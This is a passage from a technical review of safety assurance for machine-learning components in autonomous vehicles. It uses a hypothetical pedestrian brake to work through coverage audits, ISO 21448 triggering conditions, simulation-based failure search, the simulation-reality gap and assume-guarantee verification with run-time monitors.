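Anyone who later finds a gap in the data can follow this chain back to the safety requirement that the gap affects. Such chains are unusual. The survey *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Hawkins and Shahbeigi, 2025) found little work that systematically derives requirements for learned components and links them to the requirements for the whole system.

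The last requirement is very hard to meet. With three or four levels per feature, there are 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. The dataset has about 52,000 images, or 30 per combination on average. But Hawkins wants the features represented for every class of sign, and with 43 classes there are 74,304 combinations, more than the number of images. Even if many of these are impossible, most of the rest will have few or no images.

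Hawkins reports a shortage of images in heavy rain, which the developers remedied by adding synthetic ones. Warning signs for particular wild animals were also scarce, so the developers merged them into one class. This evens out the counts, but the merged class can now reach its quota with no examples of one of the animals. Two people labelling the same image could also disagree about the levels, such as whether fog is "none", "low", "med" or "high". Recording visibility in metres would avoid this, and a weather service could report how often a given visibility occurs.

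The National Academies recommend deciding how much data each condition needs by measuring a *learning curve*, which plots accuracy against the number of training examples. Suppose the hypothetical brake fails in 2% of foggy encounters after training on 1,000 of them, and each quadrupling of that data halves the failure rate. The brake would then need 16,000 foggy encounters in training to reach a target of 0.5%. The curve will level off sooner if fog completely hides some people from the camera.

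### A coverage audit for the brake

An auditor now sorts the 10,000 test encounters by weather, light and road type. The auditor has noticed that the domain omits precipitation, so the weather categories include rain and sleet.

| | Town, day | Town, dusk | Town, night | Country, day | Country, dusk | Country, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry and clear | 4,600 | 420 | 1,480 | 1,700 | 130 | 270 |
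| Rain | 700 | 70 | 260 | 220 | 18 | 32 |
| Fog | 61 | 9 | 14 | 16 | **0** | **0** |
| Sleet | **0** | **0** | **0** | **0** | **0** | **0** |

Eight of the 24 cells are empty, and several others have too few encounters to support a claim. To show that the failure rate in a cell is at most 1%, the maker needs about 300 encounters there without a failure, by the rule of three. Only five cells have that many. They contain 8,900 of the 10,000 encounters, although 7,200 would have been enough for all 24 cells if the maker had collected 300 in each.

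That calculation gives 95% confidence for each cell separately. With 24 cells, at least one of the bounds could easily be wrong. To be 95% confident in all of them together, the maker needs about 615 encounters per cell, or roughly 14,800 in total.

Some empty cells are more urgent than others. Suppose a quarter of the foggy encounters on the coast happen on country roads at night. That one untested cell could raise the brake's failure rate on the coast by as much as five percentage points, while the six sleet cells together could raise it by only one. The maker can fill the foggy cell with new test drives or simulation, or exclude it from the domain. Exclusion helps only if the car can recognise those conditions.

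The auditor has to repeat the count for the training data, since a test set can be well balanced even if the detector was trained on hardly any examples with fog.

### How the cells multiply

If attribute $j$ has $k_j$ levels, crossing $m$ attributes gives

$$N = k_1 \times k_2 \times \dots \times k_m$$

cells. Four more attributes, each of them reasonable, make the audit of the brake almost a hundred times larger:

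| Attributes crossed | Cells | Encounters needed at 300 per cell |
|---|---|---|
| Weather (4), light (3) and road (2) | 24 | 7,200 |
| Adding clothing (3) | 72 | 21,600 |
| Adding the person's movement (4) | 288 | 86,400 |
| Adding the car's speed (4) | 1,152 | 345,600 |
| Adding one person or several (2) | 2,304 | 691,200 |

Testers often settle for *pairwise coverage*, which requires every pair of levels to appear together somewhere in the data. The seven attributes have only 205 such pairs. But pairwise coverage can miss combinations of three or more levels. The audit table includes encounters in fog at night (14), in fog on country roads (16), and on country roads at night (302), but none in fog on a country road at night, which is the most urgent gap on the coast.

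Experts can add the combinations that worry them most. In Hawkins's example, they chose some for the final tests that human drivers or earlier automated systems find hard, such as an obscured sign in fog and poor light. This is a sensible use of a limited budget, but the choice of combinations then depends on what the experts expect to be hard.

### Triggering conditions and the four areas

An audit should look for what ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard for harm without malfunction, calls *triggering conditions*. The current text (ISO, 2022) defines these as conditions in a scenario that activate a *functional insufficiency* and so set off a reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. A functional insufficiency is either a gap in the specification or a limit on performance. In the standard's example, an emergency braking system with no fault mistakes a road sign on a motorway for a vehicle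 and brakes. The triggering condition is whatever circumstance led to the mistake, and the insufficiency is the weak classifier.

For the invented brake, fog is a triggering condition and the detector's weakness at low contrast is the insufficiency. Worn tyres can also be a triggering condition if the specification assumed good grip. Misuse can also trigger a hazard, such as when a driver switches on a motorway function in a town. ISO does not count a driver falling asleep as a triggering condition, because sleep makes an accident more likely or worse but does not cause the system's mistake.

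Under the standard, a condition is a *potential* triggering condition until someone establishes that it can contribute to such behaviour. Sleet is a potential triggering condition for the brake because the auditor found no sleet in the tests and doesn't know how the detector would respond to it.

The standard also sorts scenarios into four areas, according to whether the engineers know of them and whether they are hazardous:

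| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: a person crosses in clear daylight, and the brake works. | Area 2: a person crosses in fog, and the team knows the detector may miss them. |
| **Unknown** | Area 4: blossom drifts past the camera, which nobody considered, and the brake works. | Area 3: a wide umbrella hides a person's outline, which nobody considered, and the detector misses them. |

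Yang and colleagues explain that the aim is to reduce the risk from areas 2 (known hazardous scenarios) and 3 (unknown hazardous scenarios) to an acceptable level. Discovering the umbrella problem moves it from area 3 to area 2, but the car is no safer until someone changes the car or its operating domain.

A coverage audit can count only conditions that somebody has named, so it reveals little about area 3. Random testing can still put an upper bound on how often area 3 causes failures, even if the causes remain unknown. If 10,000 encounters from the service mix produce no failure with an unlisted cause, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.03% on the rate of such failures.

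Yang and colleagues hope to do better with STPA. They argue that if analysts derive scenarios from the control diagram instead of starting with a ready-made list, a complete set is possible in theory. Their results for a motorway driving system are preliminary. They found 13 hazards and published a partial list of unsafe control actions, but left the analysis of the four areas to a later paper. Their diagram includes a model of the driving environment, and that model still depends on what the analysts think of.

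### What the standards require

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, is under revision. The work began in October 2025, according to *Road vehicles*, a project page of the German standards institute DIN. The second edition was still a working draft in July 2026, so the 2022 text remains the one to follow in late 2026.

Its counterpart for machine learning is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It gives datasets their own life cycle, from safety analysis and requirements through verification and validation to maintenance. According to Hawkins, developers must refine the description of the possible inputs, report any part of that input space where the component does not meet its safety requirements, and trace each data requirement to a safety requirement. The life cycle must also allow for changes when a shortcoming in the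 data appears in service. If the brake's maker had followed that rule, the data team should have heard about the coastal fog.

UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, requires a *safety case*, a structured argument in which evidence and reasoning support every claim. The third edition added self-driving lorries in 2023. Kaakai and colleagues, writing about aviation, find its definition of an operating domain consistent with those in other road-vehicle documents, but it defines "edge case" differently from their paper. A supplier to both industries therefore cannot assume that covering the edge cases for one also covers them for the other.

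The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published its guidance as concept papers. The first issue, from 2021, used the idea of a machine-learning constituent, which Kaakai and colleagues build on. In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, Ryan and McDermid cite the second issue, from 2024, as part of a general move towards rigorously defined domains, which limit the training data and help set the parameters for verification. They think it is a mistake for engineers to rely too heavily on this approach.

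### Whose domain is it?

A declared domain makes a safety claim testable. A maker that claims only that a brake is safe "in normal driving" can call the conditions of any crash abnormal. But if the declared domain includes visibility down to 50 metres, a miss when visibility is 60 metres counts against the claim.

At the SAFECOMP computer safety conference in 2024, Ryan and McDermid objected to relying on written domains for neural networks, though they accept them for conventional machines. Engineers can build a part to work in a certain temperature range, and a simple sensor can detect when the temperature leaves it. Operators also understand the machine's surroundings much as its designers did. A neural network receives arrays of numbers, and the differences that affect its output may not be the ones people would list. In their example, a detector labels street art on a building as a bus.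 Fog may be harder for people than for a network. Ryan and McDermid expect that more data and a more detailed human description will close a few gaps but create false confidence about the others.

Ryan and McDermid propose using the human description to design the component, then examining the trained network to find the domain in which it actually works. Engineers would handle each gap between the description and this domain elsewhere in the system if they could. They would retrain only for severe gaps that they could not handle otherwise, because retraining may move the domain's boundary again. Ryan and McDermid are unsure how feasible this is, and they offer no method for examining the network and no experiment. The hardest step is probably translating the findings into terms that a safety analyst can use.

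Their objection is strong against an audit that only counts training examples, because a thousand foggy images in the data don't show that the network can cope with fog. It is weaker against a test. If the brake passes 300 foggy encounters without a failure, the 1% bound holds whatever features the network uses, provided those encounters resemble those in service. Tests can easily fail to meet that condition. If every foggy test used the same dummy in the same coat, the cell would look full, but the result would be weak evidence about people in other coats. Kaakai and colleagues allow for this problem with their category of novelty, and the National Academies expect systems on open roads to meet new kinds of object even inside their domain.

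Engineers can look for such hidden differences by comparing failure rates within a cell. If the brake fails in 2% of foggy encounters overall but in 10% of those on cobbled streets, the domain probably needs another attribute, such as road surface. The human description would still be necessary, because a driver or regulator cannot check a limit defined only as a region of a network's internal values.

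### A domain for general-purpose models

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, wants to extend operating domains to general-purpose models such as GPT-3. She argues that most audits examine a model's general properties without stating where people will use it, and that such a model has too many possible uses for anyone to assess its risks. Aviation authorities avoid this problem by certifying a particular design against particular requirements, rather than vehicles in general. Khlaaf therefore wants a separate risk assessment for each intended use.

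Her domain has five headings: the application, the people involved, the part of the system where harm could arise, legally protected characteristics such as race and age, and assets such as data and money. Assessors go through these headings and look for hazards in the interactions between them. In one of her examples, a program for detecting skin cancer was trained on data that represented some skin tones poorly, so it may miss cancer in patients with those skin tones.

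The number of cells multiplies quickly in this proposal too. For a single application, her lists contain 8 kinds of people, 6 parts of the system, 19 protected characteristics and 7 assets, which gives 6,384 combinations before anyone uses the finer subdivisions. The headings also have no ranges or units, so it is much harder to tell whether a question about sleep and alcohol falls outside "human health" than to measure whether visibility is below 50 metres. Ryan and McDermid's objection also applies, because a model may handle two requests very differently even if an assessor would put them under the same heading.

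Khlaaf's paper does not cover how to estimate probabilities, which she calls an open problem because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. Assessors can therefore use her framework to decide where to look for harm, but not to estimate how often it will occur. The framework is also easier to apply when an organisation uses a model for one narrow purpose. A hospital that uses a model only to summarise discharge letters can describe those letters and test a sample of them, but a company that sells the same model for any purpose would first have to restrict what its customers may do with it.

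## Searching for dangerous conditions in simulation

The coverage audit of the hypothetical brake found no tests in which the car encountered a person in fog on a country road at night. Waiting for such encounters in traffic takes too long, and staging them with real people would be too dangerous. In a simulator, engineers can set the fog, road and time of day, place a virtual person in front of the car and repeat the encounter thousands of times.

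### From a suspected cause to a measured one

Hazard analysis identifies suspected failures, such as a detector missing people in fog. To test one, engineers choose which conditions to vary and a range for each, such as visibility from 50 to 1,000 metres and speed from 10 to 70 km/h. They run the controller in simulation at many combinations of these values and record where it fails. The results might show that fog causes failures only above a certain speed.

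The comparison is clearest when only one thing changes. *Fail2Drive* (2026), a benchmark for self-driving programs, pairs each altered route with an unaltered one at the same place and with the same traffic. Engineers could test the brake the same way, running 2,000 encounters in clear air and repeating them in fog with the same people, speeds and roads. At the failure rates assumed for the brake, about 40 of the foggy runs would fail and probably none of the clear ones, which would show that fog causes failures in the simulator.

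The simulation also has to be *closed-loop*, meaning the controller's commands move the virtual car and so change what its camera records next. Engineers who replay a recording can check whether the detector finds a person in each image, but not whether the car would stop in time.

### A learned drone in the wind

In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) combine STPA with perturbation testing, in which engineers disturb a finished controller and measure how its performance changes. A policy trained by reinforcement learning has no separate parts to draw in a control diagram, so the researchers divide the mission into phases instead. They train the policy on the whole mission with a single reward, then test it on one phase at a time.

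The test case is a simulated quadcopter that delivers packages in a forest. It may fly at up to 15 m/s, must stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles and must deliver the package within 0.5 metres of the target. The first hazard on the team's list is flying closer than 0.25 metres to an obstacle. After 20 million training steps, the team divided the mission into three parts: takeoff and point-to-point flight, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing.

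The published results cover obstacle avoidance, in which the drone has to get from one side of a tree to the other. The team listed four unsafe control actions for this phase, including avoiding the tree too late and avoiding it too weakly. The general procedure includes sensor noise, delays, sluggish motors and fog, but the team reports results only for wind and the arrangement of trees.

| Wind | Reported success rate | Failures, if 20 runs | Failure rate still possible (95% confidence) |
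|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 | 14% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% | 0 | 14% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% | 1 | 22% |
| 9 m/s | 55% | 9 | 65% |
| 18 m/s | 40% | 12 | 78% |

The last two columns assume 20 runs at each wind level, the number of flights Senczyszyn and colleagues report for the scenarios whose flight paths they show. The upper limits come from the exact calculation that the rule of three approximates.

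The experiment gives good evidence that strong wind causes failures. Only the wind changed, and the difference between no failures and nine in 20 runs is very unlikely to be chance. Some of the failures at 18 m/s may be unavoidable, because a drone with a top airspeed of 15 m/s would drift backwards in that wind whatever its controller did.

The results give much weaker support for the safety limit that the team draws from them. Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in wind up to 4.5 m/s, with obstacles that do not vary in size. But the drone failed one of 20 runs at 4.5 m/s, which is compatible with a true failure rate of 22%. Success falls from 95% at 4.5 m/s to 55% at 9 m/s, and the team tested no speeds in between, so it is unclear where the drop occurs. It would be easy to add hundreds of runs and the missing wind speeds in a simulator.

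The definition of success is a bigger problem. Even with a single tree and no wind, the drone came within 0.25 metres of the tree, which is the hazard the team set out to prevent. These flights still counted as successes because the drone got past the tree. If every breach counted as a failure, the success rate in still air would be below 100%, and the drone might not meet its safety requirement at any wind speed.

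The limit also fits the mission poorly, because a forest has wind and many trees of different sizes. Success fell to 90% with three trees and no wind, and the team reports no test that combines several trees with wind.

Senczyszyn and colleagues then added three million training steps at each wind level and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles. They leave the results to future work, so there is no evidence yet that the changes helped. They also acknowledge that the whole analysis assumes a faithful simulator.

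### A boundary that does not depend on one detector

The drone's results hold for only one trained policy. *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search* (Sharifi, Shin and colleagues, 2023) looks for limits that remain valid when the learned component changes. It searches for combinations of situations and component errors that make the whole system unsafe, regardless of which component makes the errors.

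The emergency brake provides a simple example. Suppose a person steps out $d$ metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), and the detector misses them for the first $t$ seconds. On the dry test track the car needs another 9.6 metres to stop, so it hits the person if

$$13.9\,t + 9.6 > d$$

At 30 metres, the car can tolerate a miss of about 1.5 seconds, or only about 0.8 seconds if worn tyres halve the friction. A *hazard boundary* separates the safe combinations of distance, friction and miss length from the unsafe ones. It does not depend on how the detector works.

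Sharifi and colleagues apply the idea to Pylot, an open-source self-driving program, in the driving simulator CARLA. The car must stay at least 1.5 metres behind the vehicle in front. The scenario has seven parameters, including the weather, the time of day and the number of pedestrians. The search algorithm also generates the output of Pylot's obstacle detector, which can include up to two fictitious obstacles. Each obstacle has 11 parameters for its type, timing and position in the image, which brings the total to 29.

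Pedestrians in CARLA move at random, and small changes in input can produce large changes in behaviour, so there is no sharp line between safe and unsafe. Sharifi and colleagues instead call a region unsafe if more than a set share of the combinations in it break the requirement. In their experiments this share is 10%. For each combination $x$, the algorithm counts how many similar combinations were unsafe and calculates a confidence interval for the true share, from $L$ to $U$. It then gives $x$ a score:

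$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{\max\big(|U - 0.1|,\ |L - 0.1|\big)}{0.9}$$

A low score means that $x$ lies near the 10% boundary and that enough simulations support the estimate. An interval from 5% to 15% scores about 0.06, and one from 40% to 60% scores about 0.56.

The search for low scores is a *cooperative co-evolutionary algorithm*, which evolves scenarios and detector outputs as two separate populations:

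1. Create ten random scenarios and ten random detector outputs.
2. Combine each scenario with several outputs and each output with several scenarios. Simulate every new combination and record whether the car came too close.
3. Score the combinations, and give each scenario or output the best score of any combination it took part in.
4. Keep up to three of each: the best one, and random others that differ enough from those already kept.
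5. Create new scenarios and outputs by mixing parts of the good ones and changing some values at random, then return to step 2.

After about 1,300 simulations the algorithm stops, removes near-duplicates and returns the combinations whose scores are below a chosen limit. Sharifi and colleagues compared it with random search and with an ordinary genetic algorithm, which evolves all 29 parameters together. They ran each method ten times. With a moderate requirement for how much the returned combinations must differ, the average numbers found were:

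| Highest score allowed | Interval for the unsafe share must lie within | Random search | Genetic algorithm | Co-evolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 7.3% to 12.7% | 0 | 3.8 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 5.5% to 14.5% | 0 | 9.2 | 19.4 |
| 0.10 | 1% to 19% | 0.5 | 18.8 | 57.5 |
| 0.20 | 0% to 28% | 17.0 | 29.8 | 101.6 |

Co-evolution finds many more combinations, but mostly when "near the boundary" is defined loosely. At the loosest limit, assuming 95% intervals, a combination with ten safe neighbours and no unsafe ones would qualify. At a limit of 0.01, no method found anything. An interval that narrow would require more than 4,000 simulations in a single neighbourhood, over three times the whole simulation budget.

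The intervals also assume that neighbouring combinations are independent samples. In this search, many of them descend from the same earlier combinations, so the intervals may be too narrow.

Sharifi and colleagues tested one driving program in city traffic, which took more than 1,800 hours of computing at about five minutes per simulation. Some of the invented detector outputs may never occur in practice. The researchers argue that this does no harm, since the car will never reach that part of the map. The boundary stays valid after engineers retrain the detector, and engineers can use it to build a run-time check. A new planner or different brakes would move the boundary, because they affect how the car responds to the detector's errors.

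### Learning from earlier failures

When failures are rare, most random simulations end safely and reveal little about which conditions are dangerous. Vardhan and Sztipanovits (2022), in *Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers*, use the failures that a controller had during training to guide the search. They build on a 2018 method by Uesato and colleagues, in which engineers train a second network to predict from the starting conditions whether the controller will fail. The engineers then draw many starting conditions, which takes almost no computation, and simulate only the one with the highest predicted chance of failure.

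Vardhan and Sztipanovits add a *mixture model*, a sum of several bell curves fitted to the starting conditions of past failures. Engineers can draw new test cases directly from it and update it with new failures or expert knowledge. Vardhan and Sztipanovits tested both methods on a simulated car that learns, through reinforcement learning, to brake for an obstacle 100 metres ahead. The table gives the average number of simulations needed to find a failure, over 100 failures.

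| Road | Random search | Failure predictor | Mixture model | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant friction | 10,738 | 6 | 3,991 | 3 |
| A patch with varying friction | 22,252 | 36 | 4 | 5 |

On the road with the patch, the controller trained for 15,000 episodes. A random test of the same length would have about a 50% chance of missing every failure. The mixture model did badly on the simpler road, probably because the failures it learned from were unlike those of the finished controller. A controller that improves during training stops making its early mistakes, and those that remain may occur under different conditions.

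A search that finds a failure every five runs does not mean that the controller fails 20% of the time. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of a situation in service and $q(x)$ its probability in the search. Engineers can recover the failure rate in service by *importance sampling*, which weights each failure by the ratio of the two:

$$\hat r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\,:\,\text{run } i \text{ fails}} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

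Suppose engineers simulate 10,000 encounters for the brake, half of them in fog. About 100 foggy runs fail, along with an average of 0.5 clear runs. On the coast, only 20% of encounters are in fog, so the engineers weight each foggy failure by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and each clear one by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. The brake's estimated failure rate on the coast is (100 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1.6)/10,000 ≈ 0.41%. The method works only if the search can reach every situation in which the controller fails.

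Most demonstrations of rare-failure search have used simple driving programs. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applied two methods to the planner of a commercial self-driving truck. In the simulation, another vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck while random errors distort its measured position. The truck never collided in 2,000 random runs, whereas a standard academic driving model crashed in 40% of its runs. By the rule of three, the truck's collision rate under these errors could be as high as 0.15%.

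The first method, *adaptive stress testing*, uses reinforcement learning to train an adversary to choose position errors that cause a crash while remaining as likely as possible. It produced a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs. The second, *diffusion-based failure sampling*, trains a generative model on random errors, keeps the 30% of its samples that bring the vehicles closest together, and retrains the model on those. It produced nine collisions in 300 runs. In four of them, the truck would have had to brake harder than it physically could. Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner.

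The diffusion method's lower success rate does not make it worse. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) scores such methods on how often their samples fail, how well the samples match the common kinds of failure, and how much of the full range of failures they cover. The adversary's samples often failed, but it showed *mode collapse*, finding the same kind of crash again and again. Its crashes also required far less likely errors than the diffusion method's crashes did.

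An error's calculated likelihood depends on the noise model. Warner and colleagues add up a separate log-probability for each moment, which treats the errors as independent over time. Under that model, an error that pushes the measured position the same way for several seconds is almost impossible, but a misaligned sensor could cause one on every trip. Engineers should therefore check whether a real fault could produce a crash before dismissing it as unlikely. The study leaves open how well its results transfer to real trucks.

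### When the simulator and the road disagree

A simulator's builders decide what fog does to an image, which objects can appear and how sensors err. If they share the controller designers' blind spots, the search will miss the same dangers. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing practice at several companies, reports that practitioners judge a simulator by its purpose. One that is good enough for testing a planner may be unsuitable for testing perception. Some practitioners named lighting, shadows and sensor behaviour as hard to reproduce, and a camera-based brake depends on all of these.

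In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) compared simulated and real failures directly. They drove a small model car around indoor tracks and built a simulator of the same car and tracks. They tested two controllers, a neural network that steers from camera images and a modular program that locates obstacles with a depth sensor and then plans a path. They also tried *mixed reality*, in which the real car drives while software inserts virtual objects into its sensor data.

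| Test | Failures of the real car | In simulation | In mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either controller, obstacles on straight sections | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular program, obstacles in and just after a bend | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Neural network, obstacles in and just after a bend | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Neural network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Modular program, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

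The simulator missed the modular program's failures at the bend and the network's failures in the unfamiliar room. It also showed the network failing at the bend, which never happened on the real track. To find the cause of the modular program's failures, the researchers gave its planner the true positions of the obstacles. The real car then completed all eight runs, as the simulated one did. The failures had come from errors in sensing, which was harder on the real track than in the simulator.

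The experiment included few runs, and a model car indoors differs greatly from a road vehicle. It still shows that a simulated record without failures can be completely misleading. The results also make mixed reality look promising, though less so for fog, which changes the whole image rather than one part of it as an inserted obstacle does. To test in fog, engineers would again depend on a model of the condition they want to test.

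More simulated runs would not have revealed the missing failures. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, explain that repetition reduces random variation but not systematic errors in the model. A second simulator does not rule out these errors either, because two simulators can agree with each other and both differ from reality. The paper reviews 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality in driving, of which only 61 reported more than one of four kinds of measurement: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. One kind of measurement can be a poor guide to another, because a difference in image quality may have no effect on the car, while a small difference in timing may determine whether it stops.

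They call for sets of paired tests, in which engineers run the same encounters in simulation and in reality and publish all four combinations of pass and fail. Suppose the maker of the brake chooses 200 difficult foggy encounters and runs each in the simulator and with a dummy on a closed track:

| | Passes on the track | Fails on the track |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes in simulation** | 180 | 6 |
| **Fails in simulation** | 10 | 4 |

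The simulator and the track agree in 184 of 200 encounters, or 92%, but a useless simulator in which the brake never fails would agree in 190. The simulator predicted only four of the ten failures on the track, and most of the failures it predicted were false alarms. A maker who wants to use the simulator to support a safety claim should worry most about the six encounters that passed in simulation but failed on the track.

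Track tests are expensive, so the choice of encounters matters. In *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026) treat the simulator as a useful but biased source of information about real failures. Their method uses a few tests of the real system to learn how its failures relate to simulated ones, corrects the predictions, and picks the next tests where failure seems likely and earlier tests are sparse. The correction gives the simulator more weight when its results correlate with the real system's, and almost none when they don't.

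In one experiment, Parashar and colleagues searched for scenes in which a program fails to detect vehicles in real photographs, using computer-generated copies of the scenes as hints. With the hints, 24% of the scenes their method chose were failures, compared with 17% without them. Results on the copies and the photographs had a correlation of about 0.5. In a planning task that used replayed recordings to predict closed-loop failures, the correlation was only about 0.15 in the regions where failures occurred, and the hints hardly helped. On a real four-legged robot, with 30 tests in each run, their method found severe failures that a competing method missed, but they repeated the comparison only twice.

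For the brake, such a method could direct the few available track tests to the speeds and fog densities where the simulator is least reliable. It could not correct for a factor missing from both the simulator and the track. If the simulator omits droplets on the windscreen and the track's fog machine leaves the glass dry, every paired test will miss the droplets' effect.

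## Proofs of safety that hold under stated assumptions

Simulation can't cover every encounter the brake might face. For some control loops, engineers can instead calculate every state the car could be in after each step, for all starting points and permitted errors at once. These states form the *reachable set*. If none of them is a collision, the loop is safe under the assumptions of the calculation.

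### Two steps of a braking proof

Suppose a car travels at 10 m/s (36 km/h) towards a person who stands 19 to 23 metres ahead. Every half-second, a neural network estimates the distance from the latest camera image. If the estimate is 17 metres or less, conventional code applies the brakes and holds them until the car stops. The engineers assume that each estimate is within 1 metre of the true distance, and that the brakes slow the car at 5 m/s² or more, about what a friction coefficient of 0.5 allows. The car then needs at most $10^2/(2 \times 5) = 10$ metres to stop.

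**Step 1.** The person is 19 to 23 metres away, so the estimate is between 18 and 24 metres. The car does not brake and travels 5 metres, which leaves the person 14 to 18 metres away.

**Step 2.** The estimate is now between 13 and 19 metres. If the person is within 16 metres, the estimate is at most 17 metres, and the car brakes with at least 14 metres left. If the person is farther away, the car may continue for another 5 metres, which leaves 11 to 13 metres. The next estimate is then at most 14 metres, so the car brakes.

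In every case the car starts braking with at least 11 metres left and needs at most 10, so it stops at least a metre short.

Now suppose the estimate can be wrong by 4 metres. After the first step, a person 14 metres away may appear to be 18 metres away. The car continues and has 9 metres left when it brakes. With the weakest permitted grip, it hits the person at about 11 km/h. The proof fails, and the calculation shows a sequence of errors that causes a collision.

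With test-track grip, the car would stop in 5 metres and the same errors would be harmless. For a largest error $e$ and a lowest deceleration $a$, this brake is safe if

$$12 - e \;\ge\; \frac{50}{a}$$

It can tolerate errors of up to 2 metres at 5 m/s² and 7 metres at 10 m/s². Engineers who set the two limits separately would miss this trade-off.

This proof uses only a bound on the network's error. If a network receives a few numbers, such as distance and speed, engineers can include the network itself in the proof by calculating the range of each unit's output from the ranges of its inputs. For example, if $x$ is between 1 and 2 and $y$ is between 0 and 1, a unit that calculates $\max(0,\, 2x - y)$ has an output between 1 and 4. Over many units, the calculated ranges can become wider than the real ones, so a proof can fail even when the controller is safe. *Assumption Generation for the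 Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) describes existing proofs of this kind as intractable for systems that work from camera images.

A bound on the error also needs to be justified. Tests can establish an upper limit on how often the estimate is off by more than 2 metres, but only if operating conditions resemble the test conditions. In fog, the network may miss the person altogether, and then the error has no limit.

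### Contracts between parts

*Assume-guarantee reasoning* divides a proof among the parts of a system. Each part has a contract stating that it provides a guarantee $G$ if its surroundings satisfy an assumption $A$. The brake might guarantee that the car stops short of the person if the estimates are accurate, the tyres grip and a new estimate arrives every half-second. The supplier of the car's computer can prove before the sale that estimates will arrive on time, and the brake's engineers can then rely on that proof. Nobody can offer a similar guarantee about the weather, or about whether the owner will replace worn tyres.

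Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, point out that engineers cannot establish assumptions about the surroundings until those surroundings are fixed, which in an open environment happens only after deployment. They propose proving the guarantee beforehand and checking the assumption in service. The contract then becomes

$$(A \Rightarrow G)\;\wedge\;(\neg A \Rightarrow \text{Alarm})$$

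The second half is harder to achieve than it looks. Their example is a program that calculates the distance travelled from satellite positions. Each line of input should contain a time, a latitude and a longitude. Suppose a new sensor adds altitude to each line. One version of the program reads the altitude as the next time value, and the values probably soon break the rules and trigger an alarm. Another version ignores the extra number and still gives the right answer. But if the line breaks disappear, the second version reads only the first position and calculates a wrong distance without triggering an alarm, because the values it read were all valid.

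The alarm depends on what the program has read, which may differ from what is actually there. A check on the brake's distance estimates has the same weakness if the detector misses the person.

### Leaving out the network

In the braking example, "every estimate is within 2 metres" is a stronger assumption than the proof needs. The car can still stop if it waits at 15 metres, but not if it waits any closer. The estimate therefore matters only at the decision made when the person is between 10 and 15 metres away, and it must then be 17 metres or less. That requirement is the *weakest assumption* under which the rest of the system is safe. It allows the network to overestimate by 30 metres when the person is 40 metres away. It also allows any underestimate, so engineers would need a second requirement to prevent braking on a clear road.

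Păsăreanu and colleagues generate such assumptions automatically. Their case is an experimental system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. A 24-layer network called TaxiNet estimates from a camera image how far the aircraft is from the centre line and at what angle it points. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and 35 degrees of its direction. The method has four steps:

1. Divide the aircraft's position and heading into a few ranges each, and model the controller and the aircraft's motion as a finite set of states. The controller can command "straight", "left" or "right".
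2. Check that this model is safe if every estimate is correct. In the taxiing case it was.
3. Allow the network to produce any estimate at all, and work backwards from the unsafe states to find the estimates that lead to them.
4. Remove those estimates. The sequences that remain form the assumption.

Păsăreanu and colleagues prove that the resulting condition is the weakest possible, meaning that a camera and network satisfy it if and only if the whole modelled system is safe. It permits some wrong estimates. If the aircraft is more than 2.7 metres to the right of the line and points more than about 12 degrees to the right, the network may estimate that the aircraft is near the line and points right, or that it is to the right and points straight ahead. Either mistake still makes the controller turn left, which is correct.

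The assumptions are also small. With three ranges for position, the model of the controller and aircraft has 99 states and the assumption has 7. With 101 ranges, the model has 92,709 states and the assumption has 301, and the calculation took about 82 seconds on a laptop.

To use the assumption as a run-time check, the researchers had to generate a stricter version that refers only to the estimates, since the aircraft's true position is unknown in service. Suppose the aircraft starts on the centre line and the first estimate makes it turn right. According to the model, it is now to the right of the line and pointing right, so the next estimate has to make it turn left. If it doesn't, the monitor stops the system.

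The monitor in effect works out the position from the known start and the commands since then. If a gust or a slippery surface makes the aircraft move differently than the model predicts, the monitor will compare the estimates with the wrong position. The model is also coarse, because at each step the aircraft either stays in its current range or moves into the next one.

A second tool confirmed that the monitored system never exceeds the limits in the model. The researchers also used the network's errors on 11,108 images to estimate how often the monitor would intervene. For both networks they tested, the probability of a stop approaches 100% as the journey gets longer, though more slowly for the more accurate one. In their published model, when the aircraft is left of the line, the network classifies it as near the centre 68% of the time. At those error rates, the monitor would stop about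 8% of journeys by the second estimate.

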